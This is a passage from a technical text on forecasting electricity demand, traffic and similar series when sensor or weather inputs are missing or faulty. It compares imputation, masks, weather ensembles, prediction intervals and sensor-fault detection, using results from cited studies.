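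Many systems instead estimate the missing values first (*imputation*) and then run an ordinary forecaster. The danger is that the forecaster gives these estimates the same weight as measured values.

The harm this does depends on the guess. Suppose again that demand rises by 2 MW per degree, and temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C and a correlation of 0.9 from one hour to the next. The table shows the extra squared error, in MW², for a forecaster trained on clean data when the thermometer has sent no readings for some time.

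| Hours since the last reading | Repeat the last reading | Use the average | Shrink the last reading towards the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 19 |
| 6 | 94 | 100 | 72 |
| 24 | 184 | 100 | 99 |

Repeating the last reading works well for an hour, but after a day it is much worse than using the average. Shrinking the last reading toward the average by the right amount works best throughout. GRU-D, a recurrent network, does this and learns how quickly each sensor's last reading goes out of date.

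In a linear model, imputing a missing input does no harm if the imputed value is the best estimate from everything the forecaster knows. If the response is nonlinear, even that estimate causes the same bias as a calibrated weather forecast. The larger problem in practice is that imputation methods often produce poor estimates.

In *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) deleted 20% to 70% of the readings in several datasets. They ran seven forecasters on the incomplete series, then again after a neural network had filled the gaps. On the electrical transformer data (ETTh1), imputation raised the mean absolute error of all seven, for example from 0.324 to 0.386 for PatchTST. On the electricity consumption data, it more than doubled every model's error.

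For road traffic in Los Angeles, imputation lowered the mean absolute error of six of the seven models but raised the mean squared error of six, so it seems to have reduced typical errors while adding some large ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that forecasting directly from incomplete data is better. But they had trained the imputer with only 10% of readings missing, so the test mainly shows how much a poorly trained imputer can harm forecasts. *Investigating a Model-Agnostic and Imputation-Free Approach for Irregularly-Sampled Multivariate Time-Series Modeling* (2025) likewise found that larger imputation errors go with larger forecast errors.

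A good imputer can recover much of the lost accuracy. In their highway tests, Shabanpour and colleagues tried two alternatives to replacing a failed detector's readings with their average. The first estimates the readings from the working detectors by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small. The second, their own method, works inside the network and predicts the failed detector's embedding from the other detectors' embeddings. It learns to do this during training, when detectors are hidden at random. The table shows the MSE for the detectors that kept working, with the history-only baseline set to 100.

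| | PEMS03 | PEMS04 |
|---|---|---|
| All detectors working | 57 | 37 |
| Half failed, average filled in | 107 | 64 |
| Half failed, readings estimated by ridge regression | 66 | 51 |
| Half failed, embeddings predicted | 58 | 36 |

Predicting embeddings almost eliminated the damage on both networks, but the method depends on knowing which detectors have failed. When Shabanpour and colleagues withheld that list from the trained model, so that it used the averages instead, its error was 31% to 38% higher with half the detectors out. The results come from only two random seeds. On a third network, PEMS08, the error fell by about 15% when half the detectors failed, which suggests that the model wasn't making the best use of the complete data.

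### Marking which readings are real

A *mask* is a table of ones and zeros that records which readings are present. *Stacked Bidirectional and Unidirectional LSTM Recurrent Neural Network for Forecasting Network-wide Traffic* (Cui, Ke and colleagues, 2020) describes a traffic forecaster that uses a mask alongside imputation, estimating each missing reading from its memory of earlier steps. The network also receives the mask as input, so it can treat estimates differently from actual readings.

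Pasqual, Tomasetto and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-tolerant shallow recurrent decoders for sparse sensing with missing sensor measurements*, compared four ways of using a mask in a transformer:

- add the mask to the input as extra series, much like Gauch and colleagues' flags;
- use it to strengthen or weaken parts of the network's internal state;
- make the network ignore time steps at which every sensor is missing;
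- let the network learn from the mask how much attention to give each time step.

The task was to reconstruct currents and water levels across a region from a few sensors, so it tests how well a network handles gaps but not how errors grow with lead time. One dataset was a simulation with ten sensors, eight of which had artificial gaps. The other used four real water-level stations in the North Sea, with readings available between 49% and 100% of the time. The table shows the mean absolute error as a percentage of the range of values.

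| Method | Simulation | North Sea |
|---|---|---|
| Best use of a mask | 2.51 | 0.86 |
| GRU-D | 3.14 | 0.88 |
| Repeat the last reading | 3.90 | 0.88 |
| Fill in the average | 3.77 | 0.94 |
| Use only sensors without gaps | 4.37 | 0.96 |

In the simulation, masks cut the error by a third compared with simple imputation, but in the North Sea they cut it by only about 2%. That small gain is doubtful, because the top row shows whichever of several versions had the lowest test error. Pasqual and colleagues attribute the narrow range of results to noisy readings and the small number of stations.

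Adding the mask to the input worked best in the simulation, but a similar design tended to do worst in Gauch and colleagues' tests when whole products were missing. One likely reason is that their three products measure the same weather, so averaging the remaining ones makes sense. Sensors in different places measure different things, so the network needs an input showing which one is missing.

### Running the forecaster on many weather forecasts

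Weather services express uncertainty through *ensembles*, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions or versions of the weather model. A utility can run its demand model on each forecast and pool the results. This gives a range for demand and corrects the bias that comes from using a single temperature forecast when demand responds nonlinearly to temperature.

Raw ensembles are usually biased, and their members are too similar to one another. Ludwig, Arora and Taylor (2022), in *Probabilistic Load Forecasting Using Post-Processed Weather Ensemble Predictions*, corrected both problems before forecasting Great Britain's midday demand. Their weather data came from ECMWF's 51-member ensemble and its single high-resolution forecast. The method has four steps:

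1. For each weather variable and lead time, replace the ensemble with a corrected distribution. For temperature, this is a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the high-resolution forecast, the ensemble's main run and the average of the other members, plus a constant. Its variance is $b_0 + b_1s^2$, where $s^2$ is the variance among the members. The weights come from the previous 30 days.
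2. Draw new values from the corrected distributions and put them in the same order as the original members. The member that was warmest at a given time gets the warmest new value for that time.
3. Run the demand model on each resulting weather path.
4. Pool the demand forecasts into one distribution.

The second step keeps each path realistic. If each temperature were drawn independently, a path could be far too warm at one moment and far too cool at the next. These errors would partly cancel in a model that responds to several temperatures, so the range for demand would be too narrow.

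Ludwig and colleagues fitted their regression model to actual weather up to 2016 and tested it on 2017. The table shows its MAPE with different weather inputs.

| Weather input | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 6 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | 4.53% | 4.44% | 4.42% |
| Ensemble, corrected and reordered | 5.01% | 5.05% | 5.30% |
| Ensemble, corrected only | 5.40% | 5.46% | 5.42% |
| Raw ensemble | 5.49% | 5.51% | 5.32% |
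| None | 6.71% | 6.85% | 6.87% |

One day ahead, the corrected and reordered ensemble kept 78% of the benefit of knowing the actual weather, compared with 56% for the raw ensemble. By the sixth day, the two ensembles performed practically the same.

Reordering helped more than the correction itself, which is surprising because in a linear model the order of the values affects the range of the pooled forecast but not its average. But Ludwig and colleagues' model contains terms that combine wind and temperature, which could explain part of the gain. They didn't test a single weather forecast as input, so the results don't show how much accuracy comes from using an ensemble.

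Correcting an input forecast can also help without an ensemble. *Enhancing energy system models using better load forecasts* (Möbius, Watermeyer and colleagues, 2023) used the German grid operators' demand forecasts to predict electricity prices. The demand forecasts were too low on average, and their errors persisted from hour to hour. Correcting them with a simple model of past errors reduced their MSE by 26%. With the corrected input, the MSE of the price forecasts fell by nearly 15% in hours with high prices.

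### Prediction intervals when an input fails

A prediction interval is too narrow for faulty inputs if its width was estimated from errors made with intact ones. In the linear example, suppose the part of demand that temperature doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 10 MW. With accurate temperatures, an interval of ±16.4 MW contains 90% of outcomes. If the sensor develops noise with a standard deviation of 5 °C, the standard deviation of the forecast error rises to 14.1 MW, and the same interval contains only about 76% of outcomes. The interval would have to widen to ±23.3 MW to contain 90%.

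*Conformal prediction* sets the width of a prediction interval from a model's errors on held-out data. For a 90% interval, it uses roughly the error that 90% of those forecasts stayed below. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) shows that these intervals have the right coverage on average even when covariates are missing, with any model or imputation method. The held-out data must contain the same kinds of gaps as the data in use.

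Intervals with correct average coverage can still have low coverage when an input is missing. If an input is missing from 5% of forecasts and coverage is only 60% in those cases, coverage of 91.6% in the rest brings the average to 90%. The same paper therefore proposes intervals with the right coverage for each pattern of missing inputs.

This problem appeared in Huang and Chang's air-quality forecasts, where the intervals had good coverage overall but coverage dropped sharply after long outages. Those outages affected the target's own sensor, however, so the results don't show what would happen if a covariate failed. Intervals can also be too narrow when every input arrives. In Ludwig and colleagues' test, the 95% intervals contained fewer than 95% of outcomes, even with the corrected and reordered ensemble.

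A utility can prepare for a known gap in temperature data by deleting temperature from past records, rerunning the forecaster and using the resulting errors to set a separate prediction interval for forecasts made without it. With 11 covariates, there are 2,048 possible combinations of present and missing inputs, so the utility would have to group similar ones. This method also assumes that outages happen at random. If sensors tend to fail during storms, errors from ordinary days will understate the uncertainty.

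### Detecting a fault and switching models

When a covariate fails without being marked as missing, a monitor can compare each reading with an expected value and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. The utility then switches to a history-only model. Suppose a fault is present a fraction $q$ of the time. The monitor misses a fraction $m$ of faulty periods and raises false alarms during a fraction $a$ of fault-free time. Let $E_c$ and $E_f$ be the main model's MSE with clean and faulty inputs, and $E_h$ that of the history-only model. Switching lowers the average error if

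$$q(1-m)(E_f-E_h) > (1-q)\,a\,(E_h-E_c)$$

The left side is the error avoided through correct alarms, and the right side is the error added by false ones. In Hu and Ai's results for electricity prices, with the history-only error set to 100, DAG's error was 72.5 with intact covariates and 132.2 with noisy ones. At those values, if noise is present 5% of the time and the monitor misses a third of it, switching to the history-only model is worthwhile as long as false alarms take up less than about 4% of fault-free time.

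*Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% for one simulated scenario on a wind-farm benchmark, but the detector missed three of nine faults. All three were gain faults, in which a sensor read 5% or 10% too high. The detector's design prioritized avoiding false alarms over detecting small faults.

With those rates, the average error in the DAG example would be 74.4, compared with 75.5 without a detector and 73.9 with a perfect one. Exogenous dropout at a rate of 0.3 would give 75.4 without a detector. The example assumes that missed faults are as harmful as detected ones. In practice, the faults a detector misses are often small and do less damage, though they can last longer because nobody repairs the sensor.

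A monitor also has to distinguish faults from unusual weather, or it may discard a correct temperature reading during a heat wave. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) tested a monitor on this task in a simulation. At the main site, the monitor detected 91% of sensor faults and raised about one false alarm every 37 days. When the alarm went off, it identified the right cause for only about three quarters of the faults, and waiting longer helped little.

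A correct alarm can still make the forecast worse if it triggers a switch to a model that doesn't use the faulty inputs. On PEMS04, with half the detectors failed and only averages filled in, switching from Shabanpour and colleagues' shared model to the history-only baseline would have raised the MSE by 56%. On PEMS03, switching would have helped with half the detectors out, but not with 40% out. In Ludwig and colleagues' demand forecasts, dropping the corrected and reordered weather ensemble would raise the one-day-ahead MAPE from 5.01% to 6.71%. The utility should therefore test the main model with the same inputs missing before deciding when to switch.

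### A covariate that was useless from the start

In *UniCA*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an add-on that lets foundation models use covariates without being retrained. To test it, they added a covariate of pure random noise to all their benchmark datasets. The table shows the average of four error measures, each divided by the error of a forecast that repeats the last value.

| Covariates | Chronos-Bolt | TimesFM |
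|---|---|---|
| None | 0.472 | 0.473 |
| Real covariates | 0.457 | 0.472 |
| Real covariates and noise | 0.468 | 0.475 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the add-on is highly resilient to noise. The changes are small in absolute terms, but the noise removed nearly three quarters of the benefit that Chronos-Bolt got from the real covariates. TimesFM had gained almost nothing from the real covariates, so the noise had little benefit to remove.

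A model can also ignore a useless input more easily than it can compensate for the failure of a useful one. If the noise is present during training, as it presumably was here, the model can learn that it is unrelated to the target. In a linear model, the fitted slope for the noise is then close to zero, so the noise has little effect on the forecast. The slope isn't exactly zero because a limited sample always contains some chance correlations, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

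By contrast, when a useful temperature sensor breaks after training, the model has already learned a steep slope for it, so the sensor's noise directly affects the forecast. To measure that risk, Han and colleagues would have to train the add-on with accurate covariates and replace them with noise only during testing.
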